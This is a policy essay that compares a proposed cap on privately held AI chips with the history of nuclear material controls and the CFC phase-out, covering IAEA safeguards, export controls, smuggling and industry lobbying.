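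The rules were lighter for uranium and thorium ore. Nobody needed a licence until the ore had left the ground, small quantities were exempt, and the Commission could not demand reports that would discourage prospecting. A chip law could make similar allowances for gaming cards.

The monopoly was easy to impose because the government had made most of what it claimed, and there was almost no private property to take. *Nuclear Power*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, describes how the Commission took over the entire programme of the Manhattan Engineer District, the Army organisation that built the bomb. An American ban on AI chips, by contrast, would start with around 14 million H100-equivalents, nearly all privately owned.

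### Why the monopoly ended

The government loosened its monopoly as more companies wanted to use nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors. In his *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, President Eisenhower (1954) expected the act to advance both public and private development. But Congress kept government ownership of the fuel in section 52, so power companies could own reactors but had to lease the fuel.

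By 1964 nuclear power was becoming a normal business. A New Jersey electricity company planned a large reactor at Oyster Creek without financial help from the Commission, because it expected the plant to compete with fossil fuel. On 26 August, President Lyndon Johnson signed a law that ended compulsory government ownership of nuclear materials. In *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, Johnson (1964) called the old requirement "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry".

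The government also wanted to avoid the expense of owning the fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission (1965) estimated that stocks of enriched uranium for power reactors might otherwise have tied up $3 billion to $4 billion of public money by 1980. By comparison, the Commission's net cost of operations in the 1964 financial year was $2.7 billion. Private ownership would add perhaps 0.02 to 0.04 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour for most reactors, but the Commission expected competition and new services to offset this. Both the Commission and industry representatives testified for the change.

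The transition to private ownership took nearly nine years. Private ownership became optional at once, and power companies had to own their fuel after June 1973. The Commission guaranteed to buy the plutonium their reactors produced until the end of 1970. From 1969, it could also enrich privately owned uranium for a fee.

Congress (1964) replaced government ownership of the material with a licence requirement for owning, possessing, transferring, importing or exporting it. The Commission had to refuse a licence that would harm national defence or create an unreasonable risk to public health, and it could still take material if it paid compensation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing in 1975.

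Possession without permission was therefore illegal both before and after 1964. The American government did not need to own the material to control it, which suggests that a licence and register could achieve much of what a ban on possessing chips would, at far less expense. A complete prohibition may also not last long. Pressure to relax the nuclear monopoly grew with the civilian industry, even though nobody doubted that the material was dangerous, and a chip ban would face a large civilian industry from the start.

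### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Most countries without nuclear weapons have promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep the promise. It calls these checks safeguards and applied them in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International. India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular items.

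Under a comprehensive agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and gives the agency information about the plants that handle it. Each plant keeps accounts, and inspectors compare the records with what they can count or measure. They also use seals, cameras and samples from the surroundings. At the end of an accounting period, they calculate how much material is missing:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

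Reactor fuel comes in separate assemblies that inspectors can count. Plants that handle powders and liquids are harder to check because every measurement has some error. If a plant handled 800 kilograms of plutonium in a year and its accounts were accurate to 1%, the uncertainty would be 8 kilograms.

The IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This amount allows for losses in manufacture and is 8 kilograms for plutonium. The glossary also estimates conversion times, or how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts. The detection goals in the last column, which determine how often inspectors visit, come from an older IAEA glossary.

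| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Either one in unused compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either one in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

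The agency applies these goals in states where it has not concluded that there is no undeclared material. In other states, it may accept longer goals. The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the state already has secret facilities, has tested its processes, and has built the other parts of the weapon, according to agency assumptions quoted by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a Washington think tank. On those assumptions, a state that diverted plutonium metal could make it into weapon parts before the agency's one-month deadline for detecting the diversion. The agency therefore relies partly on deterrence, and it concedes in its glossary that it cannot give absolute assurance.

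The significant quantity is a compromise too. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, stresses that it is not the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, and if the IAEA did the same, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. The agency is chronically underfunded, according to Moore, so member states would argue over any change. The IAEA still uses the original values, which date from 1980.

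### Eight kilograms and sixteen chips

MIRI's cap of 16 H100-equivalents also combines a quantity with a time. On the assumptions behind it, a cluster of that size reaches the draft's approval threshold in 7.3 days and its prohibition threshold in about two years. The comparison with nuclear material is useful, but a chip is more like a production plant than like plutonium. Four kilograms of plutonium doesn't grow over time, whereas eight H100s keep adding to their total computation and would reach the prohibition threshold in about four years. No cap on chips can make a given total of computing impossible, so the authorities have to choose how long reaching it should take.

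Chips are easier to count than nuclear powder. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so nobody has to estimate how many are in a rack. But an inspector learns much less from finding them all present. If all the plutonium is still in the vault, nobody has made a bomb from it, but a full rack of chips looks the same even if it finished an illegal training run the night before. A count is therefore useful only alongside monitoring of what the chips are doing.

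The two systems differ even more in how they treat holdings below the limit. States must declare nearly all their nuclear material, including amounts far smaller than a significant quantity, though they can get exemptions for small amounts and some uses. MIRI's draft leaves holdings of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. To catch every run above the approval threshold on such clusters, inspectors would need to visit at least once a week, which is not feasible. One visit every two years might catch a run at the prohibition threshold, if inspectors could recognise it, but they would first need to know where the clusters were.

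Arms-control experts also worry about breakout time, the time a state would need to build a weapon after openly abandoning its promises. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft may leave too little breakout time because it allows large clusters to remain. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run, a hundred times the prohibition threshold, in about 12 days. Monthly inspections would not prevent this, so the government would need people or devices on site that could stop a run at once. Scher and colleagues say that scrapping the chips and the factories could lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but they chose the milder rule to keep existing AI services available.

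### What supply controls caught and missed

In May 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreeing on common guidelines, which they sent to the IAEA in 1978. Each member enforces the guidelines through its own export laws. The IAEA's glossary describes two parts. One covers nuclear material, reactors and specially designed equipment, and generally requires the buyer to accept safeguards. The other covers ordinary industrial goods that could make a major contribution to a weapon. Members added the second part in 1992, after Iraq had shown the need for it.

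Tighter rules also changed how determined buyers obtained equipment. Tahir (2009) reproduces a text in which the International Institute for Strategic Studies argues that black and grey markets became more important after 1974, when suppliers began to restrict trade between governments. Chip controls have had a similar effect in China, where dealers now sell chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell there.

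Before the Gulf War in 1991, IAEA inspectors checked that Iraq's declaration of its nuclear material was correct, but they had no good way to check that it was complete. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the inspectors regularly visited its declared material and found nothing wrong. After the war, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme that had bought much of its equipment from Western companies.

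Such discoveries led the agency to change its methods. In 1993 it began a reform programme to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct, which led in 1997 to a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. States choose whether to accept the extra obligations. In 1999 the agency concluded for the first time that all the nuclear material in a state was in peaceful use, including any the state might have failed to declare.

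A chip register could fail in the same way as the old safeguards if inspectors visited only registered clusters. But a domestic authority could search other premises with a warrant, whereas the IAEA depends on the consent of the state it is investigating.

The network run by the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan shows how long a supply operation can survive. In the 1970s, Khan worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to a uranium-enrichment company and took designs for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for reactor fuel or weapons, back to Pakistan. He helped build Pakistan's programme with equipment from foreign companies, and later sold the technology. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the centrifuge's spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea. In October 2003, Western authorities intercepted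 a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later.

The interception ended Libya's programme but came too late to affect Pakistan's. Most American chip prosecutions have also come after the chips were exported. The Khan case is more encouraging about detection, because buying from abroad exposed Libya to discovery. A country that made everything itself would leave fewer traces for investigators.

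The United States saw the danger of centrifuges long before Khan. In 1960, according to the National Security Archive, the Secretary of State and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission tried to persuade Western European allies to put new centrifuge research under secrecy and export controls. West Germany then had the world's most extensive programme and was conducting it openly. The Commission's staff believed that secrecy could restrict only the latest advances, the Archive reports, so safeguards and controls on uranium would matter as well. Governments trying to restrict AI research would have the same difficulty with any training method already published.

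### Do supply controls work against determined states?

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), the physicist R. Scott Kemp argues that governments rely far too much on these controls, because nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled goods. The design dates from the 1960s, and ordinary manufacturing is now good enough to produce it. Kemp also argues that secret centrifuge plants are extremely difficult to detect. If both claims are right, restricting technology cannot prevent proliferation, and governments must address the reasons states want weapons.

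Kemp supports this with the history of centrifuge development in about twenty countries and with formerly secret American and British government studies. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says he also interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen nations. He concludes that technology was once a real barrier but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries in his study acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. He says existing policies would not have stopped them.

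He acknowledges limits to his conclusion. Nextgov reports that he would keep some controls because they restrict better centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. He also says that a state must know how to run a research programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed partly because of their own institutions. Controls can make those internal problems worse.

Other experts give supply a larger role. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig and the weapons analyst David Albright discussed how nuclear programmes, which rarely develop alone, get help from foreign governments, companies and smugglers, at an event described by the Carnegie Endowment (2010), an American think tank. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* likewise finds that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and concentrated on buying abroad. This weakens Kemp's case considerably, because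 several of the countries that most wanted weapons needed suppliers, while some that succeeded on their own, such as Italy and Sweden, never built weapons. Kemp could answer that the buyers chose to import equipment because it was quicker, and that they would have learned to make it under tighter controls.

Statistical evidence cannot settle the dispute, because few countries have ever tried to build a bomb. In 2012, the political scientist Jacques Hymans counted dedicated nuclear weapons projects. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded, and those took about 17 years. This decline coincides with the introduction of export controls, but Hymans mainly blames bad management in the countries that started late. Kroenig compared countries statistically and found that those receiving sensitive nuclear assistance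 were more likely to acquire weapons. That supports controlling supply, although suppliers may have chosen to help the countries that were already trying hardest.

Petrovics (2018), in *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, reaches a conclusion closer to Kemp's. She combined 14 datasets into more than 8,000 observations, each covering one country in one year between 1945 and 2012. In her analysis, a policy's success depended most on how it affected the target country's sense of security. Common forms of coercion were more likely to encourage proliferation than to reverse it, so she advises governments to reduce demand rather than capability. She compares policies in general, without isolating export controls. Governments also tend to use coercion against the most determined countries, which would make it look less effective than it is.

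Demand for nuclear weapons clearly matters. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, observes that only a handful of states have acquired the technology to produce weapons material, and that most of these have delayed or given up the option of building weapons. Kemp attributes this restraint to economic ties, alliances and the belief that responsible countries do without the bomb. The former diplomat Peter Jenkins writes that American nuclear experts have been divided since 1945 over whether to restrict supply or reduce demand. The two approaches can also support each other, because if restricting supply delays a weapons program by ten years, the government may lose power or change its mind in that time.

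How far Kemp's argument applies to AI chips depends on whether a determined owner could replace the banned ones. An American company could not make its own H100s, because chip production depends on a few specialised suppliers. This makes chips much easier to control at the source than a machine designed in the 1960s. A large state is more likely to succeed, and Huawei's plans suggest that China will be able to make more of its own chips. Kemp's argument is therefore a stronger objection to an export ban than to a domestic one.

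### How well the comparison fits

Defenders of chip controls often cite nuclear precedents. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research, so their proposals would not require wholly new kinds of power. Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear arms-control verification concluded that, with certain preparations, verifying an AI agreement need not be harder than what inspectors have already managed. These preparations are substantial and include affordable ways to check what chips are doing without revealing secrets, and a basic inspection system that governments build before they need it.

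Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued in 2025 that nuclear non-proliferation is the wrong framework for AI because AI is a general-purpose technology. Mueller's objection described earlier, that AI computing is ordinary computing, also applies here because nothing similar is true of plutonium.

The critics have a stronger case if a law covers small holdings, because millions of people own graphics cards that can run AI models, whereas few private organisations have any use for plutonium. But five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and an authority could supervise them much as the Atomic Energy Commission supervised its contractors. The nuclear comparison is therefore reasonable for clusters of 10,000 chips but poor for clusters of 16, and a possession ban that included gaming cards would have almost nothing in common with the 1946 Act.

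A chip limit would also become outdated faster than a plutonium limit. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and weapon design, and the IAEA has kept the same significant quantity for more than four decades. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the low estimate given earlier, a cap of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three to give the same protection. Nuclear regulators restrict information, as MIRI would restrict AI research, but their quantity limits do not depend on preventing others from designing better bombs.

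Chips are probably harder to detect than nuclear material mainly when they are in small clusters. Plutonium and uranium are radioactive, and handling them can leave traces that inspectors find in samples. Chips have no such signature, and a small cluster looks like other office equipment. But Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from inspectors who were visiting the country, and Kemp considers a secret centrifuge plant enormously hard to find. A data centre with 100,000 chips is probably easier to locate than such a plant.

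The most important disagreement is about the harm. When Congress passed the Act in 1946, atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities, and the Act called the weapon's military significance "evident". The effect of atomic energy on civilian life was still unknown. AI's civilian uses are already familiar, but experts dispute whether superintelligence would cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody should wait for proof when the harm could be human extinction. They say many experts put the risk at around 10%, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. If the 10% figure is even roughly right, their argument is strong. But engineers can estimate the risk of reactor accidents partly from tests and operating records, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence. A government imposing a chip ban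 would therefore have to ask owners to give up valuable property on the basis of expert judgement.

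## What does the phase-out of CFCs show?

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic chemicals that were once used in refrigerators, car air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic parts. World production fell from 1.1 million tons in 1986 to 43,000 tons in 2005 and 63 tons in 2010, according to the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank. Governments achieved this almost entirely by controlling supply, which makes the CFC phase-out the most encouraging precedent for a limit on AI chips.

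CFCs barely react with anything near the ground, which makes them safe to handle but lets them survive long enough to reach the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer, more cataracts and lower crop yields. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted the damage in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which became known as the ozone hole.

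### How the treaty worked

Governments signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) before scientists had established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. At first they agreed to cut CFCs by only half. As the evidence became stronger, they tightened the timetable twice, and in 1992 the richer countries agreed to stop production by 1996.

The treaty made its limits fairly easy to tighten. If members cannot reach a consensus, a two-thirds vote can lower the limit on a listed substance, provided that majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries agree. The new limit normally binds every member six months after official notice. A treaty on AI chips would need a similar procedure, because better algorithms would keep making any cap less effective.

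Each country has a limit on production and another on consumption:

Consumption = production + imports − exports

A government can calculate both from factory and customs records without finding out who owns refrigerators. The treaty weights each gas by its ozone-depleting potential, the damage a kilogram of it does compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. Ten tonnes of CFC-113, which has a potential of 0.8, count as eight tonnes. A country can therefore choose which CFCs to give up first, much as MIRI's cap lets owners choose their mixture of chips.

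*Annex A*, a summary by the United Nations Environment Programme, gives the phase-out timetable. Richer countries measured their cuts against 1986 levels, and poorer ones against their average for 1995 to 1997.

| Limit on CFCs | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| 50% cut | – | 2005 |
| 75% cut | 1994 | – |
| 85% cut | – | 2007 |
| 100% cut | 1996 | 2010 |

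The members must jointly agree that a use is essential before exempting it from the final cut, so no country can exempt its own industries alone. The members allowed CFCs for asthma inhalers and small quantities for laboratories. A chip ban would probably attract far more requests for exemptions, since hospitals, weather services and universities could argue that they had no alternative.

The treaty also put pressure on countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and ban their import from non-members. A country outside the treaty therefore risked losing its supply of CFCs and its customers. It could avoid the bans by showing that it obeyed the treaty's limits.

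Poorer countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could wait ten years before complying. In 1990 the members created a fund, financed by the richer countries, to pay the agreed extra costs of switching. The treaty states that the poorer countries' ability to comply will depend on this money and on access to technology. A poorer country can report that it cannot meet a limit because the help was inadequate, and the treaty then suspends the procedure for violations while the members consider the case.

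### Production fell faster than emissions

The European Union had been a major producer of CFCs. The European Commission's *Statistical Factsheet* (2009) shows that EU output of the five main CFCs fell from about 443,000 tonnes in 1986 to 7,900 in 2005, a drop of 98%. In 2005 the treaty still allowed some production for essential uses and for poorer countries.

Our World in Data's *Ozone Layer* reports that emissions of all ozone-depleting substances have fallen by more than 99% since 1989. That figure appears to describe reported consumption, because the notes explain why consumption can be negative in some years. The amount escaping into the air has fallen much less. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, estimate that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used mostly in foam, peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a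 year in the late 1980s and averaged 54,000 between 2002 and 2012. That is a fall of about 85%, although countries reported almost no production after 2006.

The difference comes from what chemists call the bank, the CFCs still inside old foam and equipment. In 2008 the bank of CFC-11 held about 1.4 million tonnes, enough to sustain emissions at that period's rate for 26 years.

### How the United States enforced the limits

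The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave each company that made or imported CFCs an allowance based on its business in 1986, and reduced the allowances as the treaty's limits fell. In 1995, the last year before the American ban, producers could make 150 million pounds, or about 68,000 tonnes. DuPont held nearly half of that allowance. The EPA required quarterly reports, so it could supervise the country's entire legal supply by checking a small number of firms.

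Companies could trade their allowances under rules that Congress added to the Clean Air Act in 1990. A firm that could close a plant cheaply could sell its remaining quota to a firm that needed more time. Trading did not add to the damage to the ozone layer, because a tonne of CFC-12 does the same damage whoever sells it. Trading would be riskier with AI chips, because one buyer could collect enough for a dangerous cluster even if the total computing capacity sold stayed within the national limit. The government would therefore also have to limit how much each owner could hold.

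Congress added a tax on CFCs to speed up the switch to other chemicals. It began at $1.37 a pound in 1990 and reached $5.35 in 1995, when it accounted for about $160 of the $250 price of a 30-pound tank. ACHR News, a trade publication for the air-conditioning industry, reports that the tax came to more than 200% of the cost of making CFCs. Without it, producers would have kept the extra profit from selling a scarce product. But anyone who avoided the tax could undercut legal sellers and still make a lot of money.

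### Why owners kept their refrigerators and cars

The treaty's definition of a controlled substance excludes gas already inside a manufactured product. American law likewise let people keep using old equipment. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice*, the country still had 80 million vehicles built before 1994 when the ban took effect, and certified distributors and garages could legally refill them from stockpiles. Converting a car to a safer refrigerant cost as much as $300. Requiring every owner to convert at once could have cost up to $24 billion, and police would have had to inspect a large number of cars to enforce it.

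Regulators could let owners keep using old equipment because it leaked CFCs and needed refilling. Once production stopped, refills became scarce and expensive, and people gradually converted their cars or scrapped them. An AI chip doesn't need refills, so its owner can run it at full speed for years after the last legal sale, as long as they supply electricity and replace parts that fail.

Existing chips would also matter more than existing CFCs did. Each tonne of CFC left in old equipment can escape only once, which limits the damage it can do, whereas chips can keep computing. On the assumptions behind MIRI's cap, the roughly 14 million H100-equivalents in the United States could together perform 10^24 operations, MIRI's limit for a single training run, in a little over a minute, although no one could actually link them all for one run. Halting sales solved most of the CFC problem, but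 it would leave a government with nearly all of its AI problem. MIRI therefore has good reason to propose a limit on existing clusters as well.

### The black market of the 1990s

Smuggling grew in the richer countries as their legal supply shrank, while poorer countries could still make CFCs. The estimates are rough:

| Period | Place | CFCs traded illegally per year | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
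| Mid-1990s | Worldwide | Up to 38,000 tons | 20% of legal trade |
| 1995 | United States | 40 million pounds (18,000 tonnes) | About 25% of the legal allotment |
| 1996 | United States | At least 20 million pounds (9,000 tonnes) | New production and imports already banned |
| 2006 | Poorer countries | Up to 14,000 tonnes | Halfway through their phase-out |

EFCTC's *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs* gives both the worldwide figure and the 2006 figure, and attributes the 2006 figure to UNEP. EFCTC represents European makers of the replacement gases, who lose sales to smugglers, so it has a reason to prefer high estimates. But American officials, who would have looked better with a low number, also described a very large trade. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, CFCs were second only to cocaine among contraband entering the port of Miami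 by 1995.

High profits explain the volume of CFC smuggling. The Minnesota Daily reported that CFCs cost less than $2 a pound in India or Mexico and between $13 and $20 on the American black market, so a smuggler could make roughly $22,000 to $36,000 on a ton, before expenses. At the Chinese resale prices given earlier, a single smuggled H100 bought for around $31,000 brings a similar profit of about $16,000 to $31,000, and customs officers are much less likely to notice one circuit board than a ton of refrigerant.

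The American government responded with a joint task force in Miami called Operation Cool Breeze. It seized more than a million pounds of CFCs, won 17 convictions and recovered $5.4 million from foreign accounts, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Newest item on black market*. The largest case by late 1995 involved almost 4,000 tons worth $52 million at retail, and a jury found the defendant guilty on 34 counts. One smuggler went to prison for 57 months. In 1994 the EPA had lifted the import quota on used CFCs to encourage recycling, but smugglers exploited the change, so the agency began requiring permission for imports of used CFCs. An exemption for second-hand chips would need a similar safeguard.

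In the roughly three years to January 1997, federal agencies seized 1.5 million pounds of smuggled CFCs, less than a tenth of what officials thought had entered in 1996 alone. Enforcement raised the risk for smugglers but stopped only a small part of the trade. The illegal market later faded, probably as much because the old cars that used CFCs wore out as because of the prosecutions.

Legitimate companies helped enforce the CFC phase-out. In about 1994, DuPont noticed that CFCs were selling for less than it thought any lawful producer could charge, and inferred that illegal supplies were arriving. Firms that had invested in replacements wanted the rules enforced, because cheap contraband kept customers from switching. A ban on AI chips would have fewer such allies. Cloud companies with licensed facilities might report illegal competitors, but a group that trained a model for its own use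 would not take customers from anyone.

Smugglers then moved on to the replacements for CFCs. HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs, were limited next, and a Miami company illegally imported more than 400 tonnes of one of them. HFCs contain no chlorine and barely harm the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. The members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in 2016 to reduce them. The limit for most richer countries is now 60% of their baseline and will fall to 30% in 2029.

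American prosecutors have since charged a man with smuggling HFCs across the Mexican border, the first such case. According to Sumability's *Cracking Down on Black Market Refrigerants Contributing to Climate Change*, a federal task force seized enough of the gases in 2022 to match a year's emissions from powering 173,000 homes. Seizures don't show how much got through, so it is hard to tell whether enforcement has improved since the 1990s, but the incentive to smuggle clearly remains. A government should expect smuggling when it restricts a product that old equipment still needs and other countries still sell cheaply.

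### The factories that the atmosphere exposed

Air measurements revealed the most serious known violation of the CFC ban. By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 for uses that release it. Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues had been tracking the gas at remote stations around the world. Its concentration fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017.

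Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys CFC-11 at a rate that scientists can estimate, which makes it possible to calculate how much people are adding:

Emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the air

In 2016 the atmosphere contained about 230 parts per trillion of CFC-11, or around 5.5 million tonnes. CFC-11 lasts 57.5 years on average, so about 95,000 tonnes should have broken down that year. The total was falling by only about 24,000 tonnes a year, so by this rough estimate new emissions must have replaced the other 70,000 or so. Using fuller models, Montzka and colleagues estimated emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016, which was 13,000 more than the average for 2002 to 2012, give or take 5,000.

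Other measurements supported the result. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by 50%. Rising emissions widen this difference because most come from the north and air takes time to mix across the equator. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 concentrations also began to rise and fall with those of industrial pollutants from eastern Asia, which they had not done before 2013.

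Researchers had to consider innocent explanations for the apparent increase. Montzka and colleagues concluded that changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere might account for as much as half of it. Demolished buildings release CFC-11 from old foam, but that should have happened first in the countries that used the most foam in the 1970s, such as the United States, where emissions were falling. Without new production, the bank of existing CFC-11 would have had to leak twice as fast as it did 15 years earlier to explain the data. The most likely explanation was that someone was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

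Finding the source took another year and instruments closer to it. In 2019 Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues used measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They combined these with weather data to simulate where each plume had come from. The researchers wrote in Dialogue Earth that they had traced an increase of around 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for 40% to 60% of the global rise. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency had already visited China in 2018 and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 in foam factories, according to the group's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*.

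China inspected its industry and announced stricter enforcement. Inspectors found much less illegal production than atmospheric measurements implied, but emissions still fell. Measurements published in 2021 showed that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000, roughly the level before the violation began. Emissions from eastern China fell by about 10,000 tonnes from their 2014–2017 average, and scientists never located the source of the rest of the excess.

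The response succeeded, but slowly. About five years passed between the start of the increase and its publication, and by then much of the illegal CFC-11 was inside new foam. Researchers estimate that illegal production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the bank, which will leak for decades. The ozone layer can tolerate this delay because it responds to the total amount of chlorine, which a few years of cheating changed only slightly. By contrast, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could break MIRI's training limit in 12 days.

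No comparable signal reveals a hidden AI chip. CFCs do harm only when they reach the air, where they can be measured thousands of kilometres away. Computation leaves nothing in the atmosphere, and electricity use, as described earlier, helps to find only the largest clusters. Authorities might become suspicious if a company released a model too capable to have been trained on its registered chips, but the training would already be over, and a group that kept its model secret would give no such clue.

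### Why the phase-out worked

The simplest explanation is that CFCs had substitutes. Buyers wanted cold food and air-conditioned cars, and few cared which gas was in the compressor. Carmakers switched their new models completely to an HFC within about two years. People who gave up CFCs lost some money and convenience but could still do nearly everything they had used CFCs for.

A ban meant to prevent superintelligence cannot offer the developers it targets an acceptable substitute, because they want the capability that the government wants to prevent. But harmless users, such as hospitals or weather services, could rent time in a monitored facility and lose little except control over their own machines. A government that wanted to imitate the CFC phase-out could make those facilities cheap and easy to use before it restricted anything.

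DuPont at first opposed limits on CFCs, then supported international ones in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. It could expect to sell the replacements, which were more expensive and harder for small competitors to make. Nvidia would gain in a similar way from a law that required owners to replace their chips with new ones containing location checks and usage controls, but it would gain nothing from a law that stopped sales altogether. The CFC case therefore gives more support to rules that change what kind of chip people may buy than to a rule that leaves the manufacturer with nothing to sell.

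Visible harm also made the phase-out easier to defend. The ozone hole appeared in satellite images, and the danger of skin cancer needed little explanation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein emphasises that the American government expected such large net benefits from controlling CFCs that the country would have gained even by acting alone. Advocates of a chip ban can fairly reply that governments signed the treaty in 1987 with incomplete evidence. But those governments first committed only to a gradual cut of one half and agreed to complete prohibition only when the science was firmer, whereas Scher and colleagues would not wait for proof.

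The economist Scott Barrett credits the trade restrictions with much of the treaty's success, because they made it costly for a country to stay out once most of its trading partners had joined. This is the part of the CFC regime that a coalition could most easily copy for chips, because the few countries that control the supply chain could refuse to sell to those that rejected the limits. The threat would be much weaker against China if it learned to make enough chips of its own. A country that adopted a ban alone could not make the threat credibly, since its trading partners could buy from one another.

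Payment brought in countries that had done little to cause the problem and had less money to solve it. It did not guarantee compliance, since China had received money from the fund before its factories made illegal CFC-11. But the sums were manageable because they only had to cover the difference in cost between one chemical and another, and the treaty's preamble described the amount needed as "predictable". Nobody can estimate a similar sum for giving up advanced AI. A government that expected AI to cure diseases or secure military superiority might ask for more than any fund could offer, and it would have no cheaper substitute.

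## Who would resist a ban, and would owners comply?

Unlike DuPont, which could sell replacements for CFCs, Nvidia would have nothing to sell under a halt on chip sales. Its lobbying against much milder rules suggests that it would fight hard. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia had four lobbyists and spent $90,000 on federal lobbying in 2022, and had 34 and spent nearly $5 million in 2025. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) puts the 2025 figure higher, at $6 million, and reports another $6.04 million in the first nine months of 2026. Nvidia is worth about $6 trillion and could spend many times as much if it stood to lose its home market.

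### Chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers

Nvidia had one of its biggest recent lobbying wins in December 2025, when lawmakers left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The act would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*, the White House lobbied on Nvidia's side, while Microsoft and Amazon supported the act because it would have protected their access to chips.

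A similar fight followed in 2026. In July the Senate's version of the next defence bill included the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would write limits on chip exports into law and give Congress more oversight of export licences. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, which relays a Politico report, Nvidia and AMD then asked the Trump administration to get such provisions removed, arguing that overly broad limits would speed up China's chip industry.

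The GAIN AI Act divided the industry because it would have moved chips from one set of buyers to another. A domestic sales ban would deprive the cloud companies of new chips too, but it would let Amazon, Google and Microsoft charge more for the computing they already own. Similarly, National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) cites early market commentary that existing data centres are becoming more valuable as towns restrict new ones, because they face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents. The cloud companies would probably still oppose a ban, since they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on expansion, but they would have more reason than Nvidia to accept a compromise.

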